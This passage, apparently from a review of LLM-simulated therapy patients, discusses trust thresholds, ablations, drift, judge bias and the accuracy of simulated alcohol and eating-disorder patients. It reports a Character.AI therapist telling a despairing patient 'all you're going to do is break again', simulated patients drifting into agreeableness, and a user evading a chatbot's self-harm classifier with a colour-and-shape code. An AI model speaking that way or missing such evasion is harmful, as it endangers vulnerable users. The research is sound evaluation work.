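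| 5 | Admits that she pushed too hard and drops it | +0.25 | 2.75 |
| 6 | Waits through a long silence | +0.25 | 3.0 |
| 7 | Guesses correctly that he dreads going home some nights | +0.25 | 3.25 |
| 8 | Lets him joke his way out of a question | +0.25 | 3.5 |

If she asks about his childhood in the ninth exchange, the model receives the memory and Dennis can talk about it. Four slight gains would have been enough without the mistake in the fourth exchange. The mistake counted as a significant loss, which cancels two slight gains, so it delayed the memory by two exchanges.

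In principle, this design passes all four tests of authentic resistance. Dennis reacts to how the counsellor treats him, guards some topics more than others, resists in different ways and softens for a reason. One weakness is that the model always sees the basic part of the profile, which includes the event that brought the patient to therapy. For Dennis, that event is the argument with his wife, the topic he least wants to discuss.

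### Where the trust scale comes from

*PatientAct*'s developers wrote its cases by hand with help from a clinical psychology expert and used no patient records. The trust scale, however, comes from *Trust Modeling in Counseling Conversations* (Srivastava, Shaik and colleagues, 2025), in which annotators rated each patient utterance in 212 counselling sessions on seven levels, from active refusal to full openness.

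In these sessions, trust rose about twice as often as it fell (342 times against 162), but the average rise was 0.5 and the average fall was slightly more than 1. *PatientAct* is meant to reproduce this asymmetry, but it raises and lowers trust in steps of the same size. Its largest possible loss is half the average loss in the sessions, so a simulated patient may forgive a serious mistake too quickly. Trust also changed far less often than in Dennis's example, staying level for an average of eight or nine patient utterances in a row. At that rate, a memory with a threshold of 3.5 might not come up during a single session, which may well be realistic.

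A more basic problem is that the simulator uses trust to determine how openly the patient talks. Srivastava and colleagues had inferred trust from that same openness and from whether patients kept to the topic. The sessions can therefore show how fast openness rises and falls, but not that trust causes the change or which of a therapist's actions earn trust. The simulator's rules on these points come from clinical theory and the developers' own judgement.

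GPT-4o, which ran the simulator in its main test, may also be poor at judging trust. Without training examples, it gave the right trust level for only 23% of utterances in the sessions, while a much smaller model trained on the task reached 89%. Deciding whether one exchange raised or lowered trust is easier than naming the exact level, but nobody has reported how well GPT-4o does on the easier task.

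### What happens without each part

The developers compared *PatientAct* with three other simulators: *Patient-Ψ*; AnnaAgent, which adjusts the client's emotions during the session; and the simulator by Yang and colleagues that chooses an action before the words. They used 40 cases, half of depression and half of anxiety. GPT-4o played every client, and the same AI therapist talked to each of them for 15 turns. Ten annotators with a background in psychology rated 20 conversations per simulator from 1 to 5, without knowing which simulator had produced them. Each conversation got three ratings.

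The developers also removed one part of their own simulator at a time. One version had the whole profile in the prompt. Another kept the memories separate but ignored the thresholds. In a third, the model wrote its reply directly from the released memories, without first choosing a reaction, a behaviour and a form of resistance. These are the human ratings:

| Simulator | Coherence | Pace of disclosure | Resistance | Emotion | Realism |
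|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatientAct* | 4.37 | 4.15 | 3.82 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| *Patient-Ψ* | 3.98 | 3.65 | 3.02 | 3.83 | 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.08 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Yang and colleagues | 3.57 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 2.73 | 2.83 |
| *PatientAct*, whole profile in prompt | 3.83 | 3.40 | 2.78 | 3.53 | 3.27 |
| *PatientAct*, no thresholds | 3.98 | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.70 | 3.32 |
| *PatientAct*, no choice of reaction or behaviour | 4.15 | 3.75 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 3.55 |

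The complete simulator did significantly better than its three rivals on all five scales, with the largest lead in resistance. Putting the whole profile in the prompt reduced the resistance rating from 3.82 to 2.78, and removing any one part lowered the rating below those of all three rivals. The parts may depend on each other, because the thresholds put topics off limits, which gives the patient most of its reason to resist, and the choice of behaviour gives it a particular way to do so.

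The developers conclude that the quality of the profile matters more than what the simulator does with it during the session, partly because *Patient-Ψ*, which has no changing state, came second. But in their own removal tests, the detailed 5Ps patient with its whole profile in the prompt scored lower than *Patient-Ψ* on every scale. The differences are only 0.15 to 0.30 points and may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that a richer profile helps by itself.

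This simulator's lead over its rivals should be discounted somewhat. The raters were instructed to give the top mark for disclosure only to clients who are guarded early on and share more after "trust-building moments", which is almost a description of how the simulator works. The simulator by Yang and colleagues was also tested outside its intended setting. It simulates people who are considering a change of habit, but the therapist in this test was instructed not to teach techniques or push for a resolution.

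The developers write that the same profile can produce very different sessions depending on the therapist, but they used only this gentle one, which was instructed to respect resistance. The most important open question is whether the patient would reveal less to a dismissive therapist, and answering it would require running the same 40 cases again with one. The experiment also provides little evidence about drift, because the raters gave each conversation only a single mark for coherence.

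The sample session contains a milder form of the fault that Shaikh and colleagues found. The client says, "Um, maybe we could talk about something else for now?" and, three turns later, "Maybe we don't have to go into that right now?" A real client who wants to avoid a topic may well say this, but many would just change the subject.

### Keeping a secret and not knowing it

Why would it help to hide a memory from the model, when the designer could tell the model to keep it secret? Anything in the prompt can influence every word of every reply. If the prompt describes how Dennis hid from his drunken father and adds "do not mention this yet", the father is in the text twice, and the model has to avoid him each time it writes. Suppose it lets something slip in 5% of its replies. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one in 15 replies is

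1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

so the secret would come out in more than half of the sessions. Holding the memory back all but removes this risk, and the software's threshold does not weaken as the conversation grows, as a written instruction may.

Kim and colleagues used the same idea when they locked parts of their clients' diagrams. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. They took 83 profiles from conversations between real smokers and a counselling chatbot and had GPT-5.2 play each smoker in two ways. In one version, the prompt contained the whole profile. In the other, the software first gave the model only the smoker's background, then released the smoker's reasons for quitting, reasons for smoking and possible next steps one at a time, and only when the counsellor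 asked for them.

The second version also followed rules from motivational interviewing. The smoker first had to express both sides of their ambivalence, then talk more about change than about staying the same, and only then discuss a plan. If the counsellor argued or confronted, the smoker refused to answer or defended smoking. If the session made no progress, the smoker ended it.

Three AI counsellors talked to both versions. One had instructions to be confrontational, which is the opposite of what the method teaches. These are the shares of sessions that ended with the smoker committing to a next step:

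| Counsellor | Whole profile in prompt | Hidden items and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Trained in the method by its prompt | 94% | 23% |
| Also guided by the simulator's current state | 100% | 99% |

With the whole profile in view, even a counsellor who did nearly everything wrong succeeded in 89% of sessions. Both versions used the same data from real smokers, so accurate data did not prevent over-cooperation, even in a model much newer than GPT-4o.

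The results in the right-hand column are less impressive than they look. The rules forbid a smoker to reward a confrontational counsellor, which guaranteed a result close to 0%. The counsellor that reached 99% was told which stage the smoker was in, which no human counsellor would be. Zhu and colleagues also changed several things at once, so they can't say how much of the effect came from hiding the items and how much from the stages and refusals. The removal tests in *PatientAct* separate such effects better.

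Hiding information from the model can make the patient contradict himself. A person who keeps a secret knows what it is and can avoid contradicting it. If the counsellor asks Dennis in the second exchange whether his father drank, a model that hasn't yet been given the memory might answer, "No, never touched it." When the model receives the memory seven exchanges later, Dennis seems to have either lied or forgotten part of his childhood. Warning the model that a topic is sensitive reduces this risk, because it can then dodge the question without knowing the answer. Contradictions can't have been very common in the *PatientAct* test, since the complete simulator got the highest mark for coherence.

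Hiding profile items did not make the simulated smokers invent more facts. An LLM judge found invented facts in 47% of their lines when items were hidden and 55% when the whole profile was visible, compared with 7% for the real smokers.

### The judge that preferred the simpler patient

The developers of *PatientAct* also had GPT-5.4 rate the conversations, with the same scales as the human raters. For the version without the choice of reaction, behaviour and resistance, the two kinds of rater disagreed on every scale:

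| Scale | Humans: complete | Humans: simpler | GPT-5.4: complete | GPT-5.4: simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 4.42 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.75 |
| Resistance | 3.82 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.45 |
| Emotion | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 4.35 |
| Realism | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 3.92 |

A designer who relied on the judge would have deleted the steps that human raters valued most for resistance. The judge had even received a list of warning signs, including clients who accept every suggestion or understand themselves too well. Across all conversations, its scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of only 0.09 for coherence and 0.22 for resistance, and at most 0.37 on any scale.

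The developers suspect that GPT-5.4 favours text in the usual style of its own model family, which includes GPT-4o. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rate their patients, both preferred the plain GPT-4 patient to *Patient-Ψ*, and Llama comes from a different company. Practitioners preferred *Patient-Ψ*. Perhaps language models in general mistake a clear and fluent client for a realistic one. The human raters are not a perfect standard either, as they agreed with each other only moderately (0.41 to 0.53). But they did not know which simulator they were rating, and they consistently preferred the complete version across all five scales.

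### Patients who explain themselves too well

The 5Ps and the cognitive diagram describe a patient as a clinician would, so they may encourage the excessive self-awareness that Kim and colleagues' experts noticed. If the prompt for Dennis includes "If I ask for help, people will see I can't cope", the model may have him say exactly that. Thresholds only delay the problem, because the model still receives the belief as a finished sentence when the software releases it.

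Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Caught in the Heart*, make this criticism of earlier simulators and propose one called Pandora. It first works out how the client currently understands the situation, which may be only a vague suspicion. A separate step then plans how long the reply is, how much it hedges and how openly it names feelings, using a profile of the client's speech habits that the researchers extracted from the client's lines in a counselling transcript. In their example, a client whose friend has not answered a message says, "Maybe he's upset with me, or I said something wrong," rather than explaining that he fears rejection.

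Two counsellors and two researchers judged 45 matched moments of disclosure from each simulator. They rated Pandora's lines as sounding like an AI 7.2% of the time, compared with 43% to 67% for five other simulators. Without the step that plans the wording, Pandora's figure rose to 35.6%. Most of its improvement over the best of the other simulators therefore came from how the client spoke rather than from the psychological theory behind the client.

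Pandora also scored best for revealing information at the right time and in the right order, although its planner sees all the case material up to that point in the client's story. So hiding information may not be necessary if the simulator plans each reply closely enough. The comparison somewhat favours Pandora, because it borrows its clients' habits of speech from transcripts and the researchers then measured how closely its lines resembled the original conversations. The judgements of what sounds like an AI are less open to this objection, but they too may reflect real people's phrasing as much as a better theory.

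## Telling a patient's genuine change from drift

In his third session, Dennis says, "I've been thinking I might cut down a bit." A judge that compares the line only with his persona will reject it, whether the counsellor's work over the previous two sessions led him to it or the model reverted to its usual agreeableness.

### What makes a change genuine

A genuine change has a cause in what came before. Suppose the counsellor asked Dennis in session two about the match he missed, and he went quiet. During the week, his son stopped asking him to come and watch. His remark then has a cause that is in the record and would matter to him. If instead the first two sessions were about his shifts and his week was uneventful, the remark has no cause and he has drifted.

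Almost any long conversation contains something that could explain a change in hindsight, so finding a possible cause is not enough. With a simulated patient, a designer can run a stricter test than anyone could run on a person, by removing the cause and holding the session again. The designer could replace the exchange about the match and the news about Dennis's son with neutral text, then generate session three 20 times with each version. If Dennis talks about cutting down in 14 of the 20 sessions with the original text and in 3 of the 20 with the neutral text, the cause explains most of the change. If the numbers are 14 and 13, he would have said it anyway. The neutral text has to be as long as what it replaces, since length alone can make a character drift. None of the studies described here reports such a test on a simulated patient.

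A genuine change also has to come from the patient's own motive. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 identify each client's motive for changing from the finished session and compare it with the client's profile. The two matched in only 53% of sessions with an ordinary profile prompt, and in 73% with the simulator that lets a client progress only after the counsellor mentions his motive. If Dennis's assigned motive is his son but he gives up beer to lose weight, the model has probably used a common reason for drinking less instead of his own.

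Finally, the rest of the character should stay the same. Steenstra and colleagues note that a patient's readiness to change may grow over weeks, but the aggression of someone with antisocial personality disorder should not fade just because the transcript is longer. If Dennis wants to cut down but still makes sarcastic jokes when he feels cornered, he has probably changed. If the sarcasm disappears in the same session, drift is more likely, because a talk about his son gives him no reason to lose it.

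### Ten numbers and five steps

Steenstra and colleagues tried to give every change in a patient a recorded cause. Their simulator extends one that Steenstra and Nouraei (2025), in *Scaffolding Empathy*, built for training counsellors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the patients, and the software keeps ten numbers for each of them, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Here are invented values for Dennis before and after one exchange:

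| State | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | Belief that the suffering is permanent | 2 | 2 |
| Negative core belief | Strength of beliefs such as "I'm a failure" | 3 | 4 |
| Preoccupation with drinking | How often thoughts of alcohol intrude | 3 | 3 |
| Self-efficacy | Belief that he could abstain and cope | 2 | 2 |
| Distress tolerance | Ability to bear bad feelings without acting on impulse | 2 | 2 |
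| Craving | Urge to drink | 3 | 3 |
| Motivation | Drive to take part in therapy and change | 1 | 2 |
| Ambivalence | Conflict between changing and staying the same | 2 | 3 |
| Perceived burdensomeness | Belief that he is a liability to others | 2 | 3 |
| Thwarted belongingness | Feeling of being cut off from other people | 2 | 2 |

The counsellor asks, "What was your lad like after you missed his match?" The model then goes through five steps:

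1. Appraisal. It judges the message against Dennis's beliefs and wishes and the conversation so far. He expected a lecture about beer and got a question about his son, which hurts but isn't an attack.
2. State update. It changes the numbers. Motivation and ambivalence rise by a point, and so do his low opinion of himself and his sense of being a burden.
3. Belief formation. It writes a short explanation of the change: "She asked about my lad and not the drinking, and I had no good answer."
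4. Emotion regulation. It chooses a goal, such as keeping control, and a way to reach it, such as changing the subject, intellectualising or venting. Dennis wants to avoid looking vulnerable, so he hides what he feels.
5. Reply. It writes what Dennis says: "He was all right. Kids forget. I'll have a quiet one before the next match, mind."

Another patient could take a well-meant remark differently. In an example by Steenstra and colleagues, a patient who thinks he is beyond help hears a suggestion to stop drinking altogether as a demand he is bound to fail. His hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, and he answers, "Easier said than done."

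The numbers carry the patient's mood over from one reply to the next, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the transcript each time. Other simulators track a single quantity. *PatientAct* tracks trust, and the client simulator in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) tracks readiness to change, which it updates based on whether the counsellor has addressed the client's own motives.

The weakness of the five steps is that the same model makes each change and then explains it. If Gemini tends to agree, it will read the counsellor's remarks too favourably in the first step and give a plausible reason for the change in the third. Every change in the log will then have a stated reason, even if it is really drift. Small errors can also add up. A session has up to 48 patient replies, so one unwarranted point of motivation every 16 replies would raise the score from 2 to 5 over a full session.

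A sceptical reader can still use the log to find changes that need checking. If motivation rises after a remark about the weather, for example, a designer can rerun the session from that point without the remark.

### The week between sessions

People often change because of something that happens at home, so the simulation continues between sessions. After each session, a model receives the persona, the patient's ten current numbers, the transcripts and any earlier journal entries. It writes a journal entry about the patient's week and updates the numbers. It also determines whether the patient suffered any of ten kinds of harm, including relapse, dropping out of therapy and suicide. Finally, it determines how much the patient blames the therapist, the treatment, themselves or circumstances. The next session starts from the new numbers, unless the patient has dropped out or died.

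Events in the week before session three could give Dennis a convincing reason to cut down on drinking, but the model also makes up those events. If it tends towards happy endings, it may write that Dennis spent Saturday with his son and left the beer in the fridge. His change would then appear to have a cause, although the model's drift had produced that cause. A designer could prevent this by choosing the week's events before the simulation starts, so that the drift can't affect what happens to Dennis that week. This would also make it easy to rerun the session with a different week.

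### Where the fifteen drinkers came from

The patients are based on five types of alcohol dependence that Moss, Chen and Yi found in survey answers from 1,484 people who had been dependent in the past year. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers:

| Type | Share | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Young Adult | 31.5% | Early start, few other disorders |
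| Young Antisocial | 21.1% | Very early start, antisocial traits |
| Functional | 19.4% | Later start, stable circumstances |
| Intermediate Familial | 18.8% | Drinking problems in the family, mood disorders |
| Chronic Severe | 9.2% | Most other disorders, worst functioning |

Steenstra and colleagues created three versions of each type, each at a different stage of change. The stages come from the transtheoretical model, a theory of how people give up a habit. In precontemplation, a person has no intention of changing and may not see a problem. In contemplation, the person admits the problem and is seriously considering a change. In action, the person is already changing what they do. Preparation comes between contemplation and action, and none of the 15 patients starts there. In that stage, according to *CAMI* (2025), the client has committed to change. Dennis would start in precontemplation,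 and his remark in session three would put him at the beginning of contemplation.

Each AI therapist conducted 30 separate courses of treatment, with the common patient types repeated more often, so nine were with Young Adults and only three with Chronic Severe patients. These proportions may not suit a test of therapy, because the survey behind them sampled the general US population, as *NESARC Findings on Alcohol Abuse and Dependence* (Caetano, 2006) explains. Many people who are dependent on alcohol never see a therapist, and those who do probably have more severe problems on average. The researchers chose the equal split between the three stages themselves.

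The survey describes what people are like, not how they respond to a counsellor, and this limitation matters more for telling change from drift. The survey can help set Dennis's starting values, but it can't show whether a question about his son should raise his motivation by one point, two or none. That depends on psychological theory and Gemini's judgement.

### What the validation measured

In their questionnaire check, Steenstra and colleagues compared the values assigned to ten tracked states with the patients' answers. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.61 for negative core beliefs to 0.98 for perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness, and was 0.97 for hopelessness.

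Since the prompt included these values, the correlations show that the model followed its instructions. They don't show that real drinkers of each type are as hopeless as the simulated ones, or whether the logged numbers still fit the conversation later in a session. The researchers could have checked the fit by asking people who had seen only the transcript to estimate Dennis's motivation at several points, then comparing their estimates with the log.

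The nine raters, six professionals and three students, read 30 sessions between them and gave the patients 3.60 out of 5 for staying in character. Their mean for overall realism was 3.77, significantly above the neutral 3. They gave 3.47 for whether the patients could pass as real, and gave their highest mark, 4.27, to the simulated week.

All 30 rated sessions were first sessions, so nobody judged a patient in session three, where the question about Dennis arises. Each session apparently had only one rater, so we can't tell how far raters would agree. The raters also saw the persona, the numbers and the model's explanation for each change. Such explanations make an odd reply look more natural, and a counsellor doesn't see them.

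Even with this help, the raters' most common complaint about coherence was that patients in the action stage sounded hopeless. One rater said that such a patient "became less like the original persona description". This might be drift, or the patient might have lost hope because the therapist was hostile, as some of the AI therapists were. The log could help decide between the two, but the paper doesn't report whether the patient's hopelessness rose after a particular remark.

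A later simulator had a similar problem. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient as a network of influences in which, for example, anxiety leads to avoidance, avoidance to isolation, and isolation back to anxiety. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed patients from four simulators. They gave *SimAI* the highest mark for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) but only 3.87 for role consistency, compared with 4.47 for the best rival. The researchers suggest that the raters may have mistaken plausible changes in behaviour for inconsistency, but the raters may also have noticed real lapses.

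The network offers a way to tell genuine change from drift. To train their patient, Li and colleagues had a second model reconstruct the network from the finished conversation and rewarded conversations from which it recovered the original. A designer could reconstruct the network separately from the first and second halves of a session and compare the results. If Dennis is less anxious in the second half but still avoids people whenever he is anxious, only his state has changed. If anxiety no longer makes him avoid people, the model has drifted from his character.

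### Whether the patients reacted to their therapists

Steenstra and colleagues then used the patients to test six "therapists": ChatGPT with a minimal prompt, ChatGPT and Gemini with prompts for motivational interviewing, the Psychologist character on Character.AI, an AI with instructions to shame the patient, and an official booklet about drinking that the patients read in instalments. Each patient was due to have four weekly sessions, but only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place because patients dropped out or died.

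The study compares the other five with the harmful AI after the first session. The first two columns below follow from its regression coefficients:

| Therapist | Dropped out after session 1 (of 30) | Adverse events in first week, compared with harmful AI | Adverse events over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI | 30 | – | – |
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 17 | −27% | 217 |
| Character.AI | 13 | −27% | 268 |
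| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 12 | −26% | 262 |
| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 8 | −18% | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | −32% | 489 |

The patients responded to how the therapist treated them. All 30 left the harmful AI, which had told patients they were selfish and would never change, and no other therapist lost more than 17 after one session. But insults are easy to distinguish from ordinary courtesy. Even so, on the longer of two questionnaires about the relationship with the therapist, only Character.AI scored significantly higher than the harmful AI. If the patients can barely register that difference, they may not notice whether a counsellor asked about Dennis's son or about his shifts.

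Adverse events were frequent with every therapist. Excluding the harmful AI, the last column adds up to 1,598 adverse events in 339 sessions, or nearly five per simulated week. Thirteen of those 150 courses of treatment, none longer than four weeks, included a suicide, far more than any real alcohol clinic would expect. The model chose events from a list that contained only harms, which may have made it more likely to report some. Even so, patients' scores on a recovery questionnaire, completed before each session, rose significantly over the weeks with Gemini and the minimally prompted ChatGPT, showed no significant trend with Character.AI or the other ChatGPT, and fell with the booklet. When harm is so common under any treatment, a particular setback is weak evidence that the therapist caused it.

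Steenstra and colleagues rank ChatGPT with the minimal prompt as the safest and the booklet as the worst, based on total adverse events. But a patient who has left can't have any more adverse events. After the first session, when all the groups were the same size, the booklet had the fewest. Its total is probably the highest because so many of its patients stayed.

### Does it matter if the patient is imperfect?

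Steenstra and colleagues argue that the realism of their simulated patients is secondary, because an AI therapist that goes along with a simulated patient's delusion can presumably do the same with a real patient. In their main example, a simulated patient told a Character.AI therapist that they were a bad tool that nobody would fix. The therapist answered that "all you're going to do is break again", and the simulated patient killed themselves after the session.

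The argument holds for the therapist's sentence, which would be dangerous to say to anyone in despair. It doesn't extend to the suicide, because the model playing the patient wrote it. It also doesn't cover how often such things happen or which therapist is safest, because both depend on what the patients say and how they react.

Even the therapist's sentence is weaker evidence if no real person would have said what led up to it. In another excerpt, a patient compares their depression to a flooded mine. The therapist suggests feeling along the wall, and the patient answers that their fingers are broken, then that there is no wall, no ceiling and finally no self. One rater criticised a "metaphor argument" of this kind as two AIs stuck in a loop, while another said that people with psychosis do sometimes talk in metaphors. If the model playing the patient has drifted into such a loop, the test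 has exposed a fault in how two models interact that a person might never trigger.

Other evidence can reduce this doubt. When Li and colleagues tested chatbots in long conversations with simulated vulnerable users, the chatbots failed in ways similar to those psychologists had found by playing such users themselves. The researchers still caution that their safety estimates are only as good as the simulator.

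The argument is weakest when a therapist passes, because an over-cooperative Dennis gives a poor therapist few chances to fail, and a simulated patient can express distress only in ways that its model comes up with. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot, and concludes that simulated tests may misjudge how safe a system is in use. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, and the tests they repeated used prepared prompts rather than simulated patients with inner states. But one of their cases would be hard for any simulator to anticipate. A user invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, and Ash's safety classifier did not flag the user's later messages written only in that code.

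## Whether a consistent and believable patient is also accurate

Real users do things that simulator designers didn't anticipate. A simulated patient can therefore stay in character and convince everyone who talks to it, yet still behave differently from the people it represents.

Besides being consistent, a simulated patient can be believable, which means that people who hear or read the conversation take the patient for a real one, and accurate, which means that the patient agrees with the actual person or group it represents. Suppose a designer modelled Dennis on a real man. Dennis could have any one of the three properties without the other two:

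- Consistent only: Dennis answers every question with "I'm 45 and I drink five or six beers most evenings." This fits his persona and never contradicts itself, but nobody talks like that, and the real man drank whisky in the mornings.
- Believable only: Dennis grumbles about his boss, loses his thread and jokes about the coffee. Anyone reading two pages would take him for a real client. But he has a son on the first page and only daughters on the tenth, and the real man had no children.
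- Accurate only: The real man told a nurse that he had two beers a night and told a counsellor ten, and he described himself in phrases from a self-help book. A simulated patient that reproduced him would contradict itself and sound like a chatbot.

Researchers sometimes present evidence that simulated patients are consistent as evidence that they are accurate. For *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, an annotator correctly matched all 40 simulated conversations to ten patient profiles, where guessing would have matched about four. The paper presents this as a check on the validity of the patients. The result shows that the profiles are recognizable in the conversations, but the annotator would have done just as well if the profiles had described unrealistic patients.

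### Five women with known scores

To test accuracy, Haase and colleagues had six models play five women with eating disorders from published case reports and fill in the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire (EDE-Q) in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*. Each report includes the woman's own EDE-Q score, which provides a real answer to compare with the model's.

The EDE-Q has four scales, each from 0 to 6: restraint (dieting and food rules), concern about eating, concern about body shape and concern about weight. The overall score is their average. The researchers described each woman at three levels of detail:

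- The full version was the published case description, including her family, history and typical thoughts.
- The core version kept only what maintains the illness according to a leading theory of eating disorders, such as food rules, triggers for binges and checking one's body in the mirror.
- The minimal version gave the diagnosis, age, gender, body mass index and how often she binged, purged or exercised.

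No version included a questionnaire score. The six models, five women and three levels of detail made 90 conditions, and the researchers aimed for 50 separate runs of each. In every run, the patient described her eating over the past week, a Friday night with pizza and leftover cake in the fridge, and a corporate lunch. She then filled in the questionnaire.

Her answers hardly changed from one run to the next. For five of the six models, the standard deviation was 2% to 4% of the average score. In 30% of cases, a questionnaire item got exactly the same answer in every run of a condition. But the answers were mostly wrong. These are the average scores with the full description:

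| Woman's disorder | Real score | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT 5.4 | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 5.04 | 5.37 | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.68 | 5.52 |
| Bulimia after anorexia | 4.30 | 5.40 | 5.62 | 5.50 | 4.86 | 5.97 | 5.51 |
| Binge eating and night eating | 3.60 | 5.19 | 5.76 | 5.54 | 4.52 | 5.63 | 5.45 |
| Binge eating | 3.49 | 4.72 | 5.39 | 5.32 | 3.98 | 4.95 | 5.33 |
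| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08 | 5.23 | 4.91 | 4.84 | 5.12 | 5.37 |

All but two of the 30 averages are too high. The paper reports an average excess of 0.7 points (GPT OSS) to 1.8 points (Gemini), although the figures in the table give 0.8 to 1.6. The error depends on how ill the real woman was. Every model was within 0.43 points of the real score for the most severe case, but for the mildest, whose real score was 2.64, the models' scores ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. Testing the simulator only on the woman with bulimia would therefore make it seem more accurate than it is.

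The models could play a healthy person. When the researchers described a 25-year-old woman who enjoys cooking and is comfortable with her body, the four models they tested averaged between 0 and 0.27 on the same questionnaire, after the same questions about food. But the models could not produce a moderate illness, a gap the researchers call the "missing middle". They consider moderate cases the most relevant for training clinicians.

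### Why everyone looked severely ill

Most of the error comes from the two scales about body image. Averaged over the six models, concern about shape ranged from 5.32 to 5.65 across the five women, and concern about weight from 5.17 to 5.65. The models gave anyone with an eating disorder nearly the maximum dislike of her own body. Restraint varied more, from 3.44 for the woman with binge eating to 5.42 for the one who had previously had anorexia.

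The real body-image scores were almost certainly lower than the ones the models gave. The overall score is the average of four scales, and the woman with purging disorder had an overall score of 2.64, so her four scores must add up to 4 × 2.64 = 10.56. The models gave her 5.32 for shape and 5.17 for weight, which add up to 10.49. That would leave 0.07 points for restraint and concern about eating combined, meaning she had almost none of either.

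The models also ranked the women in the wrong order. Four of the six rated the woman with a history of anorexia as more ill than the woman with bulimia, although her real score was almost a point lower than that of the woman with bulimia. Haase and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling on body image. If every woman is at the top on those items, restraint determines the order, and the case report of the woman with a history of anorexia describes extreme dieting. Their averages only partly support this explanation, because the models scored her higher than the woman with bulimia on all four scales, and restraint accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The models also scored the woman with binge eating and night eating slightly above the woman with bulimia, despite lower restraint. The narrow range of the average scores, from 4.92 to 5.48 across all five women, may be enough to explain the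 wrong order, since small differences of any kind can reverse it.

The paper's rank correlations between real and simulated severity, 0.60 for five models and 0 for GPT OSS, do not match the averages in the table, which give correlations from 0.3 to 0.9. The reversals are still clear, though, and no adjustment that keeps higher scores higher can correct them. If a designer subtracted 1.5 points from every score, for example, the woman with a history of anorexia would still score above the woman with bulimia.

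More detail in the prompt did not help either. The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variation in overall scores, the case for 14% and the level of detail for 1%. A likely reason is that case reports list what is wrong with a person. If a model already portrays a patient as having an extreme dislike of her body, further signs of illness will not correct the portrayal. That would take a sentence such as "she seldom thinks about her weight", which few clinicians would bother to write. Similarly, a longer record of Dennis's drinking would not show that he sleeps well and likes his job.

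The 1% covers only shifts that were the same for every woman and model. If detail raised one woman's score and lowered another's, that effect would be part of the remaining 35%. Some of that 35% probably comes from effects that differed between women or models, since repeated runs of the same condition varied so little.

### Other explanations for the high scores

Three models that received only the patient's text, not her persona, also filled in the questionnaire. Their average score was 5.15, almost the same as the patients' 5.20. The researchers conclude that the exaggeration is present in what the patients say. However, these observers were instructed to imagine being the patient. A story about pizza and a corporate lunch seldom shows how much someone dislikes her stomach, so the observers had to guess, probably using the same stereotype. They also agreed only poorly to moderately with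 each other (intraclass correlations of 0.14 to 0.43).

The study's largest gap is that it had no human actors play the same women. An actor who got the case description without the scores would also have to guess how much the woman worried about her weight, and might guess too high. The error would then come as much from the description as from the model. The real scores are not exact, since each woman filled in the questionnaire once and people's answers change somewhat when they repeat it, but such changes would not push nearly every score in the same direction. All five patients were women with eating disorders, so the pattern may differ for other illnesses.

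The result also depends on what the questionnaire measures. On one about how much the disorder interferes with daily life, the woman with purging disorder actually scored 31 out of 48, the same as the woman with bulimia, the most severe case. The models overestimated her score by 8% of the scale, compared with 38% on the EDE-Q. They portrayed the disruption to her life fairly well but portrayed her view of her body inaccurately.

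The patients were consistent, and a clinical psychologist among the authors found their stories realistic, but the patients were inaccurate by up to 2.7 points on a 6-point scale.

### Stable in one illness, fading in another

The simulated students with ADHD lost most of their visible symptoms during a conversation, while the women with eating disorders kept theirs and showed slightly more. The two experiments measured different things under different conditions, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

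The eating-disorder scores came from a questionnaire that the patient filled in. Simulated people with ADHD also gave steady answers to questionnaires, but their symptoms faded in conversation, which is all that Leins and colleagues rated. The observers also had different tasks. In the related classroom experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, observers had to rate each symptom "based solely on observable evidence in the conversation". Such an observer should give a low score to a patient who doesn't mention her weight for ten minutes, but an observer who imagines being her could still give a high one.

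The interviewer's questions also differed. In the longer eating-disorder conversations, all nine scripted questions were about food or a meal, so the patient had a reason to show her symptoms in every answer. The symptoms of simulated students with ADHD also hardly faded when someone kept asking about lectures, group work and homework. The script may have caused the small rise in the women's scores. One question is about the "urges or rules" the patient notices on the Friday night, and the restraint scale rose most, by 0.21 to 0.74 points in the four models whose overall scores went up. Scores on the body-image scales were already near the top and had little room to rise.

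Conversation length is a weaker explanation. The women had nine exchanges and the students fourteen, but about two fifths of the students' decline came in the first four.

A designer could test this account by having a friend chat with the woman with bulimia about her degree for 28 turns. If the account is right, observers who rate only what she says will see her symptoms fade until she seems too well, while her questionnaire score stays unrealistically close to the maximum.

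### Setting severity inside the model

A designer who writes "moderately worried about her weight" leaves it to the model to decide what "moderately" means. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt*, propose to set the degree of impairment by changing the model's internal activity instead. Their patients have cognitive impairments like those of Alzheimer's disease, which affect memory, attention, speed of thinking, reasoning or social understanding. For a memory problem, the method works like this:

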